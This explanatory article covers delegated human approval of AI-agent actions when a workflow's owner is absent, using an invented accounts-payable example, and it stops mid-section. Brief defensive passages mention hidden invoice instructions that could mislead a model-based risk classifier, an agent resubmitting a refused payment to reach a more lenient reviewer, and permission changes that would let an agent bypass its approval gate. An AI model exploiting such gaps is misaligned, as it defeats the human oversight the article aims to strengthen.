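# Delegated approval in AI-assisted workflows when the owner is unavailable

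## What is being approved, and what does it mean to delegate the approval?

An AI-assisted workflow is a business process, such as paying suppliers or giving staff access to a database, in which an AI system prepares or carries out some of the steps. Increasingly, these systems are AI agents, programs built on a language model that can operate other software. An agent can send a payment as well as draft the memo recommending it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) identifies this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. Companies therefore put an approval gate before the more consequential steps, where the agent pauses until someone approves or refuses the action it proposes, normally the workflow's owner, who is the person responsible for it.

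When an owner is unavailable, for example on holiday or ill, delegated approval lets another person, the delegate, approve in the owner's place under the delegate's own name. The delegate's authority comes from a delegation grant, a recorded act that sets its scope, limits, start and end. Offices delegated approval of purchase orders and expense claims long before they had AI agents, and much of the software that handles absences still reflects that older practice.

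### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer runs an AI agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent matches each invoice to an order and a delivery note, and drafts payment runs, the batches in which the company pays many suppliers at once. When a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the agent proposes an update to the bank details on file. It can also request wider permissions when a task requires them. This work produces 60 approval requests a day, which go to the owner, the head of accounts payable. He is about to leave for two weeks. His deputy knows the work but has her own approval queue.

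At 60 requests a day, the deputy will receive 600 over ten working days. If she spends two minutes on each, they will take two hours a day on top of her own work. The requests also differ in how much harm a wrong approval would do. Staff can usually correct a mismatched invoice the following week. A fraudulent change of bank details sends every later payment for that supplier to a stranger, and wider permissions change what the agent can do even after the owner returns. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) separates reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it. Similarly, a draft payment run is easy to undo, but its release may be impossible to undo.

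### How an approval gate pauses and resumes work

An approver at a gate approves one operation with specific values, such as paying a certain amount to a certain supplier's account. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a production business system in which agents can use 85 software tools. Before the gate, the system checks that the input is valid, that the agent's role may use the tool, and that the agent may touch the record. It then rates the risk, raising the rating a level if the action affects more than ten records or has no undo path, and lowering it a level if the action affects only one record. If the rating is above a threshold, the system suspends the request, stores a snapshot of its parameters, and sends out an approval request. The snapshot matters because it fixes what a later approval refers to.

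Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, documents the whole cycle in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Applied to a payment run, it goes like this:

1. The agent proposes to release the run. A fixed set of rules classifies the action as one that needs a person's approval. AWS advises against leaving this classification to a language model that has read the same material as the agent, because hostile text in that material (an instruction hidden in an invoice, say) could lead the model to rate the request as low-risk.
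2. The application stores the context of the decision: the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences.
3. The workflow, which runs on an AWS service called Step Functions, issues a task token, a code that identifies this one paused step, and stops.
4. The token goes to an approval application, which presents the decision and its context to the reviewer. The notification may arrive through a queue or by email.
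5. The reviewer approves or refuses, and the application returns the token with a signal of success or failure.
6. On success the workflow resumes and the payments go out. On failure they do not.

The reviewer uses an approval application, which holds the credentials and reports the decision to Step Functions. Step Functions receives the same signal whether the owner, the deputy or any other colleague pressed the button. This makes it technically easy to arrange a substitute, but the approval application has to be built to check who may approve and record who did.

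Stored state allows the pause to last. Without it, a high-risk case cannot complete after the interruption because there is nothing to resume from, as *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) explains. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses an expense claim to describe a gate that can hold for months without keeping the agent running. An owner's two-week absence is therefore no technical obstacle. Designers can also set a time limit on the wait.

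A long wait for approval can result in an action running even though the reviewer refused it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers write a condition that determines whether a given action pauses for review. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the software checks that condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the action runs even if the reviewer refused it. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that give the same result both times. "Pause if the supplier has been on file for less than ten days" would break that rule during the owner's leave, because it would be true when the agent proposes the payment but false when the owner returns and refuses it.

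### Confirming an action, or taking it back to change it

Some gates let the reviewer only approve or reject an action, while others also let the reviewer change it. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* shows both with an agent that books employees' leave. Under simple confirmation, the agent displays the dates and number of days it is about to book, and the employee presses "Confirm" or "Reject". If the employee confirms, the agent makes the booking. Under what AWS calls return of control, the agent only prepares the booking. The employee sees it in a form, notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form. The surrounding application then makes the booking.

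Editing a request can invalidate checks already made on it, as AWS illustrates with an employee who has five days of leave left. The agent checks a request for three days against that balance and hands the form over. If the employee then changes 3 to 100, the agent's check no longer covers the request, and only the application's own validation can stop it. Similarly, if the deputy in accounts payable corrected an amount in a payment run, the new figure would not have been matched to an invoice. She would also have prepared part of a payment that she then approved. Separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both request or prepare an action and approve it, exists to prevent this. A delegation grant should therefore state whether the delegate may edit requests or only accept and refuse them, and an edited payment should go to somebody else for approval.

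LangChain's software lets a reviewer approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond if the agent has only asked a question. LangChain recommends small edits because a large one may cause the model to reconsider its approach and perform the action more than once, for example by paying a supplier twice.

The two leave-booking mechanisms suit an application whose user is also the approver. AWS recommends the Step Functions arrangement when reviewers have a separate role and respond in their own time, as the head of accounts payable and anyone standing in for him do.

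### What delegation is not

Business software offers several ways of getting a request off an absent person's desk, and they have different effects on who holds authority.

Reassignment transfers the request outright, which can change who approves it later. Oracle's *How You Reassign or Delegate Specific Approval Tasks* gives the example of a purchase order that needs approval from A1, A2 and A3 in turn. If A1 is on leave and has delegated to B1, the order goes to B1, A2 and A3. If A1 has reassigned to B1, it goes to B1 and then up B1's own reporting line, to B2 and B3. Suppose the owner in accounts payable, whose large payment runs go on to the financial controller, reassigns his requests to a friend in purchasing. The head of purchasing then replaces the controller in the chain, whereas the controller would stay if he had delegated them.

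The University of California, Merced similarly tells its staff that a delegated task still belongs to the original approver and that either person can act on it. But the terms vary between products. Oracle's *Workflow Delegation Overview*, written for a different Oracle product, describes delegation as temporarily reassigning tasks. The menu label is therefore a weak guide, and a company would do better to send a test request and see who receives it next.

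Escalation passes an undecided request to someone with different or higher authority. A request is escalated because it is overdue or riskier than expected, whereas approval is delegated because the owner is absent. Formaloo's *Approval delegation and out-of-office rules*, a software vendor's design guide, warns against treating a missed deadline as proof that the approver is away, since she may be available but waiting for more evidence. Some writers on agents use "escalation" more broadly. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent escalates whenever it suspends its work and routes a decision to a higher authority, which may be a person, another agent with more authority or an external workflow. Under that definition, all 60 daily requests are escalations, so the word no longer distinguishes the overdue ones.

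A standing rule allows, refuses or refers a type of action in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order of evaluation, in which rules that forbid come first, rules that permit come second, and anything neither covers goes to a person. The permitting rules exist to reduce the number of prompts, because people who face too many begin to approve by reflex. In AWS's version, a reviewer approves a pattern once, and later operations that fit it run without asking. AWS acknowledges that this moves human judgement from each action to the point when permission is granted. If the owner writes a rule before his leave that lets the agent match invoices under 500 euros to existing orders, nobody decides those cases while he is away, whereas a delegate would at least have had the chance to look at them.

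Leaving one's login with the deputy takes a minute and requires no software, but it amounts to impersonation, because the deputy acts under the owner's identity and the record shows the wrong person. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an internet standard for exchanging the digital credentials that prove who is making a request, and it distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some defined context and is indistinguishable from B there. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that A is acting as B's representative. The standard allows both, and impersonation under it can be limited in scope or time, or to a single use.

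A borrowed password usually has no such limits. The deputy can use it to do everything the owner can, including making his reserved decisions, which only he or another person named by law or policy may make. She can also prepare a payment under her own name and approve it under his, and the software will record the actions as those of two people.

### Handing over the approval, or handing over the work

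In the literature on AI agents, "delegation" does not usually mean one person standing in for another. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task to a system, which then performs the task on a user's behalf. Tomašev and colleagues define it as involving authority, responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries between the parties, as well as a transfer of tasks. They consider a human delegating to an AI agent, one agent delegating to another, and an agent delegating to a human, but not one person standing in for another, although they draw on research into human organisations throughout.

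Accounts payable contains both kinds of delegation. When the company installed the agent, it delegated the work of preparing and proposing payments. The owner now delegates approval to his deputy, who can approve or refuse what the agent proposes. The 60 requests keep arriving at the same rate after he leaves, but there is less capacity to judge them. The company could also appoint an AI reviewer, an AI system that approves, refuses or refers what another AI system proposes. That would delegate approval to a machine as well, which needs a separate justification because permission for an agent to prepare payments does not justify letting a machine approve them.

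### Planned and sudden absence

An owner who knows when he will be away can delegate his approvals himself. SAP's *Managing Substitution Rules in the Unified Inbox* describes how a user names a substitute, chooses a date range and turns on automatic forwarding, which sends tasks to the substitute's list for that period. The user can restrict the rule to certain classes of task. Otherwise it applies in every connected system that supports substitution, so limiting the delegation takes extra effort.

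To prepare for a sudden absence, an SAP user names a substitute in advance and leaves forwarding off. The rule takes effect only when the substitute turns it on. Customers evidently miss this step, because SAP has a support article for those who report that their unplanned substitute receives no tasks, and the remedy is for the substitute to turn the rule on. The substitute therefore decides when her own authority begins, based on her judgement that the owner is really out of reach. If nobody has named a substitute, an administrator may have to step in. Oracle lets its system administrators redirect the tasks of someone who is unexpectedly absent, in which case neither the owner nor the deputy has chosen the arrangement.

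The head of accounts payable has planned his leave, so he has time to write a grant, but he also has to deal with requests that are already pending. Formaloo recommends separate rules for new and pending requests. If his grant covered only requests the agent raises from Monday, any payments still undecided on his last Friday would have to wait until he returned.

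## Who may act for an absent owner, and who stays answerable?

The head of accounts payable needs a name to put in his grant, and his deputy is the obvious candidate because she knows the work. Whether she may approve a particular request depends on four questions, best asked in this order:

1. Does the owner hold this authority himself, and may he pass it on?
2. Does the deputy have the competence, the access and the time to use it?
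3. Is she independent of the action, having neither prepared nor requested it, and with nothing to gain from it?
4. Does the grant cover this type of action, this amount and this date?

A deputy's competence makes no difference if the owner never held the authority himself. The company can settle his authority and her competence before he leaves. Whether she is independent and whether the grant covers the request vary from one request to the next, so the software has to check both each time she tries to approve something.

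### Authority and competence

Suppose company policy lets the owner approve payments of up to 50,000 euros and sends anything larger to the financial controller. The owner can let his deputy approve a 30,000-euro invoice but not an 80,000-euro one, because that decision belongs to the controller. Policy may also forbid him to delegate some of his own decisions. Some requests may need another department's consent as well as his. For example, if the agent asks for wider permissions, the company may want its IT security team to agree.

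Competence depends on the task. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, tells them to assess whether a delegate is suitable given the degree of responsibility involved. The FCA does not regulate a manufacturer's accounts department, but its advice fits one well. The deputy may be able to judge a mismatched invoice but have no training in spotting a forged letter about new bank details. The owner could then give her the invoices and somebody else the bank changes.

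A deputy needs access to the records behind a request as well as permission to approve it. Sage Intacct's *Delegate AP purchase invoice approvals when an approver is out of office* (2025), a guide to an accounting product, requires a delegate to already have permission to approve purchase invoices. To check a change of bank details, the deputy also needs the supplier's file, the old account number and a telephone number that did not come from the letter requesting the change. If she can approve the change but cannot open the file, she has to rely on the agent's report.

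She also needs an extra two hours a day for the requests. Unless her manager reduces her other work, she will hurry through them.

### Independence, when an agent did the preparing

Separation of duties helps prevent fraud and error because a bad payment has to get past two people. In a two-person department where one person prepares payments and the other approves them, an absence leaves one person doing both unless the company brings in a third.

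Peakflo's *What Happens to Approvals When the Approver Is on Leave?*, a design guide from a finance-software vendor, recommends blocking an approval if the approver is also the requester, preparer or beneficiary, and sending the request to the next independent approver. Peakflo recommends checking for these conflicts both when the owner creates the grant and at the moment of approval. The later check is sensible because nobody can know when the grant is created which future requests the deputy will make, prepare or benefit from.

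Delegations can also form a loop, even when each grant is reasonable by itself. Suppose the owner and the head of purchasing approve each other's expense claims, and the head of purchasing goes on leave and names the owner as her delegate. If the owner then files a claim, the software routes it to the head of purchasing and, because she is away, forwards it back to the owner. Peakflo's remedy is to break the chain and send the claim to someone more senior.

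AI agents make it harder to check that the requester and the approver are different people. The log may show the agent as the preparer of every payment run, although somebody often told it what to prepare. If a deputy tells the agent to draft a payment and then approves it, the log will show two different actors, and a simple comparison of names will not reveal that she was also the requester. The software therefore has to record who instructed the agent and compare that person with the approver.

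Software will also miss some conflicts of interest. It can detect the deputy's name on an expense claim, but it probably has no record that her brother owns one of the suppliers. She has to declare that herself and leave the payment to someone else.

### Why a delegate cannot receive more than the owner has

The owner's 50,000-euro limit exists so that the controller sees larger payments. If the owner could give his deputy a 100,000-euro limit, the controller would not see payments between the two limits while the owner was on holiday, even though nobody had decided to drop that control.

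A delegate's limit can be lower than the owner's, and the grant should state it. Peakflo recommends using the owner's limit, but only within the delegated scope, and writing the choice into company policy. Under that rule, a deputy who can normally approve 10,000 euros could approve up to 50,000 while standing in for an owner with that limit. A company could instead set a figure in between, such as 25,000 euros, and send larger requests to the controller.

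Peakflo goes further and says authority should never pass downward in rank. In its example, the software does not allow an assistant vice president to name a manager below her grade. Under that rule the deputy could not stand in for the head of accounts payable at all. Peakflo's reason is that the company never authorised the junior person for such amounts. This is a good reason where company policy makes no provision for deputies, but a much weaker one where the policy lets a department head authorise a deputy up to a given sum, since the company has then authorised the deputy. The FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to delegate to "an appropriate person", and the rule does not mention rank.

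Passing authority upward can also remove a check. The controller already reviews large payment runs after the owner has approved them. If the controller also stands in for the owner, one person will supply both approvals. The same thing happens if the deputy signs first in her own right and then again on the owner's behalf. A company that wants two people to review a payment should therefore require approvals from two different people, regardless of how many roles each holds.

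### When the delegate may pass it on

Suppose the deputy falls ill on the fourth day and wants a colleague to take over. The owner chose her because he trusted her judgement, and he may know nothing about the colleague. Under the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, someone who has received authority ordinarily may not delegate it further without permission. That permission may be express, or it may follow from the nature of the work or the custom of the trade. The presumption against delegation is weaker for mechanical tasks that call for no judgement. For example, the deputy could ask an assistant to collect the invoices while still deciding herself whether to pay them.

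Approval software may forward a request without anyone considering this. If a delegate is also out of office, Sage Intacct tries to reroute the invoice up to three times before returning it to the original approver. The invoice could therefore reach someone the owner did not have in mind, or return to the owner while he is still away. The owner can avoid much of this by naming an alternate in the grant and forbidding further delegation. The alternate then receives her authority directly from the owner, who can check her eligibility before he leaves.

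### What the grant should contain

Peakflo lists nine fields for a delegation grant: the owner, one named delegate, the scope, the start, the end, whether authority reverts automatically, a reason, who created the grant, and when. It divides scope by type of document, business unit and amount. That is a reasonable core, but it omits several things that matter when an AI agent is making the requests. A fuller grant for accounts payable might look like this:

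| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Owner and source of authority | Head of accounts payable, under the company's payments policy |
| Delegate | The deputy, by name, using her own login |
| Alternate | A named accountant in another team, if the deputy is absent or has a conflict of interest |
| Actions covered | Invoices and payment runs for the German business |
| Actions excluded | Changes of bank details, wider permissions for the agent |
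| Amount | Up to 25,000 euros per payment and 200,000 euros per run |
| Start and end | Monday 08:00 to Friday of the following week 18:00, with the time zone |
| Pending requests | Included, if still undecided when the grant starts |
| Requests undecided at the end | Return to the owner |
| Editing | Not allowed; the deputy may approve or refuse |
| Further delegation | Not allowed |
| Power to stop the agent | Yes |
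| Reason | Planned leave |
| Creator and time of creation | The owner, ten days before his leave |
| Ending | Automatic; the owner or controller may revoke it earlier |

The limit for a whole run stops many small payments from adding up to a large one. The entry on undecided requests should state who decides those still open when the grant expires. Sage Intacct sends new invoices to the delegate during the absence and to the owner again afterwards. An invoice that arrives on the last Friday afternoon may still be in the delegate's queue on Monday, when her grant has expired.

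Peakflo also recommends a maximum duration for delegations, with 90 days as an example, and a notice to the requester when the acting approver changes. Without a maximum, a grant can easily outlast the absence that justified it, leaving the deputy with extra powers that everyone has forgotten.

### One named delegate or a group

Vendors disagree about whether an owner should delegate to one person or several. Peakflo insists on one, arguing that a group makes it harder to prove who held authority on a given date, and that a request may go untouched because each member expects another to take it. Sage Intacct lets the owner delegate to an individual or a user group, provided every member of the group has permission to approve invoices.

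Peakflo's argument about proof is the weaker of the two, because software can record that a group of four held authority between two dates and that one named member approved a payment at 14:10. The risk of neglect is harder to dismiss, since nobody in the group has personally failed if a request goes unanswered for a week. But a sole delegate can fall ill or have a conflict of interest, and in this example she would have 60 requests a day to handle alone. Neither vendor offers a measured comparison, so the choice depends on reasoning about the particular queue.

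For a few risky decisions, a named delegate with a named alternate seems best, because someone is always responsible for reviewing the request. A group suits a large volume of routine requests, as long as one member must claim each request and handle it by a deadline. The group's software must also keep any refusal attached to the request. Otherwise, an agent could resubmit a payment that one member refused and get a more lenient reviewer.

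### When the owner disappears without naming anyone

If the owner has an accident on the way to work, he cannot write a grant, so somebody else has to appoint his delegate. The best person to do this is whoever gave him his authority or whoever company policy names, which in this case might be the finance director. The deputy should not appoint herself, and nobody who is waiting for a payment to go through should choose the delegate.

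A system administrator can often redirect the queue, but this does not give her the authority to decide who approves payments. Peakflo therefore recommends that a second person confirm an administrator's intervention and that the administrator record a justification. Peakflo also lets the administrator reassign requests already in the queue, which matters more in an unplanned absence because the owner had no chance to clear them. In accounts payable, the finance director would choose the deputy, the administrator would enter the delegation in the system, and a colleague would check that the entry matched the director's instruction.

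A company can prepare for an owner's absence by naming a standing substitute for each role. Peakflo considers one substitute at each approval step sufficient for an organisation with fewer than 20 approvers and a flat hierarchy. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* advise that a manager who cannot arrange adequate cover may need to limit or suspend an activity, and that higher risks call for greater efforts to fill the gap.

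### Temporary cover in British financial firms

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, people in a financial firm's most senior roles need the regulator's approval before they start, so a firm cannot simply promote a deputy when one of them falls ill. According to Roberts in *Time's Up*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, the older rules allowed an unapproved person to cover such a role for less than 12 consecutive weeks if the absence was temporary or reasonably unforeseen.

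The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) revised this 12-week rule as part of a larger reform, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, so firms can no longer rely on the older wording. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes shorter deadlines for the regulators to decide on applications, which would reduce the need for unapproved cover.

The older rule waived the need for the regulator's prior approval, but only for a limited time and for certain kinds of absence. A manufacturer could apply the same idea to its internal qualifications. It might let someone who has not yet completed the company's payments course cover for two weeks, with a low limit, but not let the arrangement become permanent.

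### What the EU AI Act requires of a stand-in

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would not normally be subject to these duties, but one that screens job applicants for the same company could be. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

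The provider's side is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's online copy of the provision on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to that task must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
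- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26(2), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It sets no lower standard for substitutes. If the usual overseer of a hiring system goes on leave, the person who takes over needs all four from the first day. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so they can use a named deputy or a rota.

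Together, the two articles support giving a stand-in more than the power to refuse individual recommendations. A stand-in who cannot also halt the system may lack a power that an overseer should have under Article 14. The example grant above therefore lets the deputy stop the agent, even though the Act probably does not require this in accounts payable.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Neither can delegate to the other, because that would leave only one person. An organisation with only two qualified verifiers therefore has to stop acting on matches whenever either is away, so it needs a third to cover ordinary leave. The rule does not apply to law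 enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

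The Omnibus also softened the "AI literacy" duty, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) will still require a deputy put in charge of a high-risk system to be competent and trained.

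### Dividing responsibility

An owner who delegates approval keeps some responsibility. Guidance for financial firms reproduced in Better Regulation's *6.4 Additional Conduct Standard (c)* (2023) states that an individual may delegate day-to-day management "while retaining overall accountability". The FCA's *COCON 4.1 Specific guidance on individual conduct rules* gives examples of how a manager can fail when delegating: choosing an unsuitable person, overseeing her poorly, not keeping himself informed about what he has delegated, or accepting an implausible explanation from a subordinate without testing it.

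The FCA asks for reasonable steps. These cannot include supervising every payment, because an owner who did that would not be absent. In accounts payable, they would include choosing the deputy with care, telling her about suppliers already in dispute, arranging for the controller to oversee her while the owner is away, and having the owner examine her unusual decisions when he returns.

The deputy answers for the decisions she makes. The FCA's guidance, written for financial staff, treats entering into a transaction without a reasonable understanding of the firm's exposure as a breach of the duty to act with skill, care and diligence. By the same reasoning, the deputy cannot defend a careless approval by saying that the owner would have approved it too. She also has a duty to refuse or refer requests she cannot judge, and to speak up if the queue is too long for her to examine properly.

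The company answers for the conditions both of them work under, because it sets the approval limits, buys the software and decides how many people share the queue. The FCA expects firms to make the extent and limits of a delegation clear to those concerned, supervise it, and follow up problems at a suitably senior level. It applies similar guidance to outsourcing, and a firm cannot contract out its regulatory obligations. A manufacturer that buys an agent and an approval screen from a vendor should expect its own suppliers and auditors to take much the same view.

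Suppose that on the eighth day the agent proposes new bank details for a supplier, the deputy approves them, and 40,000 euros go to a fraudster. If the screen warned her that nobody had telephoned the supplier and she approved anyway, much of the fault is hers. If company policy reserved bank changes for the owner and he included them in the grant anyway, he is at fault. If the screen showed only the new account number and her manager had ignored two complaints about the workload, the company bears most of the fault. More than one of them can be at fault. For example, a poor screen does not excuse a deputy who ignored the one warning it showed.

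### Does the last person to click take the blame?

In practice, blame may not follow this division. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes a 2019 paper in which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone". She argues that, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, whether or not anyone intended this.

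A delegate is especially exposed to blame for problems she can't control. She did not design the approval screen or set the threshold that sends her 60 requests a day, and she cannot change either during a two-week grant, but her name is next to the payment. A more accurate approval record makes her easier to find, but it may still omit the person who decided three years ago to leave the old account number off the screen.

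The AI Act only partly protects overseers. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, which helps an overseer who was never properly trained. But Andrews notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. The article also quotes researcher Johannes Walter, who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it.

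Elish's argument is a strong objection to blaming the deputy merely because she clicked last, but it does not free approvers from all responsibility. If the deputy had the file, the time and the power to refuse, and did not open the request, she is not taking the blame for a hidden design fault. A fair investigator would ask whether another competent person, with the same screen and queue, would probably have caught the problem. If not, replacing the deputy will not prevent the next fraud, and the company should look at the screen and the queue. To judge what another person would have caught, investigators need the company's records of the version of the screen she saw, the number of requests waiting and any complaint she made, as well as her name.

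### The reported sign-off rule at Amazon

Amazon appeared to be a prominent example of a company giving senior staff the final word over AI. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on a series of outages on Amazon's retail website. According to The Decoder's account of that report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Straits Times article repeats the claim but qualifies it with "reportedly".

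In a public statement, Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reporting suggests that Amazon did tighten its procedures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail business. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a temporary 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Both accounts could be true, since extra checks on every change to a critical system would cover AI-assisted changes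 without singling out engineers who use AI. The evidence therefore supports a report of temporary extra scrutiny for critical systems, but it does not establish that Amazon requires senior sign-off for all AI-assisted work.

The incidents are also relevant to Elish's argument. Amazon attributed the AI-related outage to a user error, but admitted in the same sentence that its own systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. "User error" describes the engineer's mistake, but not somebody's failure to keep the wiki up to date or the deployment system's failure to contain the damage.

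Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave a similar explanation for a separate outage in December 2025, which the Financial Times had linked to an AI agent. According to The Stack, AWS said an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this a problem of user access control, not AI autonomy. In this case the company did confirm a new approval step, "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the review applies when an agent seeks access, both of which an engineer would need to know when their usual reviewer is on holiday.

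## Which approvals must wait for the owner?

Under the example grant in accounts payable, the deputy cannot approve changes of bank details or wider permissions for the agent. These reserved decisions stay in the queue until the owner returns. Meanwhile, a supplier that really has changed banks may go unpaid, and an agent that cannot open a folder may be unable to finish its work. Because waiting can cause such problems, a company should be able to give a reason for each decision it reserves. There are five good reasons, although applying any of them mechanically leads to bad decisions in some cases.

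### Law, contract or policy names the person

Suppose the company's agreement with its bank lists who may register a new account for outgoing payments, and the list includes the owner but not the deputy. The owner cannot give her this authority himself, because the bank is a party to the agreement and has not accepted her.

A policy that names a post is harder to apply. "The head of accounts payable approves all write-offs" could mean that a stand-in may approve them too. If the finance director appoints the deputy as acting head for two weeks, the deputy holds the post and the policy covers her. If she only has a grant from the owner, he is still the head, and the answer depends on why the policy names him. If the company just wants somebody senior, a deputy with a limit might do. But it may want one person to see every write-off so that he notices patterns, and splitting the work would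 prevent that. The deputy should not settle this herself during his leave, because she would be deciding how far her own powers extend. The finance director can settle it before the owner's leave starts, and can also remove any reservation that no longer has a purpose.

### The decision changes the limits themselves

A limit of 25,000 euros does little to restrict the deputy if she can raise it to 50,000. Changes to the agent's permissions pose the same problem, because a single approval could let it bypass the approval gate from then on. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. Under that rule, the deputy could not let the agent release 40,000-euro payments, even if her grant allowed her to change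 its permissions.

One of IMDA's case studies concerns Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for the middle 30%. Dayos keeps the agent away from the top 10%, which includes changes to permissions.

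But Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier. An access request and a permission change can both let someone open a file they couldn't open before, and the case study does not include how Dayos distinguishes them, so a company that copies this scheme has to decide for itself. IMDA reports that replacing the old ticketing system saved Dayos 121,000 dollars a year in licence costs, but gives no error counts for any tier. The case therefore shows that a company can sort requests this way, but not how safe the result is.

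Suppose the logistics department moves its delivery notes to a new folder on the second day of the owner's leave. The agent cannot read the folder, so it cannot match invoices to the notes. The deputy should not approve read access, even though it seems harmless and two weeks of matching invoices by hand would be expensive. Instead, a colleague could copy the new notes each morning into a folder the agent can already read. If that is impractical, the finance director and the IT security team could allow read-only access that expires when the owner returns.

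This reason for waiting applies only to changes that expand a person's or an agent's powers. The deputy should be free to remove a permission from the agent, or stop it, as soon as she sees it proposing strange payments.

### Nobody can undo the harm, and waiting costs little

IMDA considers reversibility a factor in how severe a mistake would be. It warns that a change may be difficult to reverse if it triggers obligations, as a contract or a sale does. Even if the database record can be edited, the other party can still hold the company to the deal.

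An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. If a company pays its suppliers on Thursdays, a clerk has three days to correct a false account number entered on Monday. The correction takes seconds, but once the payment goes out, the error may cost the company a great deal. Somebody also has to notice the error in time. Before calling an action reversible, the company should therefore know who can undo it, until when, and how that person would find out about the error.

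Dayos relies on biweekly audits to catch mistakes in its automated tier, on the grounds that everything in that tier is reversible. This is convincing for a password reset but less convincing for file access, because the wrong person may have read the files before the access is revoked.

Reserving every irreversible action for the owner would be far too strict in accounts payable, because every payment run would have to wait. Suppliers would go unpaid for two weeks, and some might stop delivering. It is better to let the deputy release runs up to a limit that caps the possible loss. She may as well leave the permanent deletion of old supplier records to the owner, even if she can judge which ones the company no longer needs, because keeping them for another two weeks does almost no harm.

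### Only the owner knows enough

Suppose the owner and a supplier have agreed by telephone that the owner will withhold 12,000 euros until the supplier repairs a faulty machine. The owner has told nobody else. The supplier's invoice matches the order and the delivery note. The agent proposes to pay it, and the deputy sees nothing wrong.

Before he leaves, the owner has to go through his open disputes and mark the invoices concerned. A rule telling her to refer anything that needs his knowledge would not help, because she wouldn't know that he knows something relevant. Once he has written down the reason, she can often make the decision herself. In this case she could refuse the invoice until an engineer confirms the repair.

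Some knowledge is difficult to put in a handover note. An owner who has negotiated with a supplier for ten years, for example, may have a good sense of whether it would accept half the money now and half next month. It is reasonable to reserve a few such decisions for the owner. If he claims that half his queue depends on what only he knows, the company relies too heavily on him and would face the same problem if he resigned.

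### No eligible delegate is independent

The deputy and her alternate go to a trade fair together, and each claims 180 euros in expenses. The company has named nobody else to approve claims during the owner's leave. Neither should approve her own claim, and letting each approve the other's would be a poor control. A two-week delay is only a small inconvenience, so the claims can wait for the owner.

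If the agent proposed paying the finance department's annual bonuses, waiting for the owner would not resolve the conflict of interest, because he would benefit along with the deputy and the alternate. The request should go to somebody outside the department who has authority over pay, such as the managing director. A delegate's conflict of interest is a reason to wait for the owner only if he is independent himself and nobody else suitable is available sooner.

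### What Singapore's framework recommends

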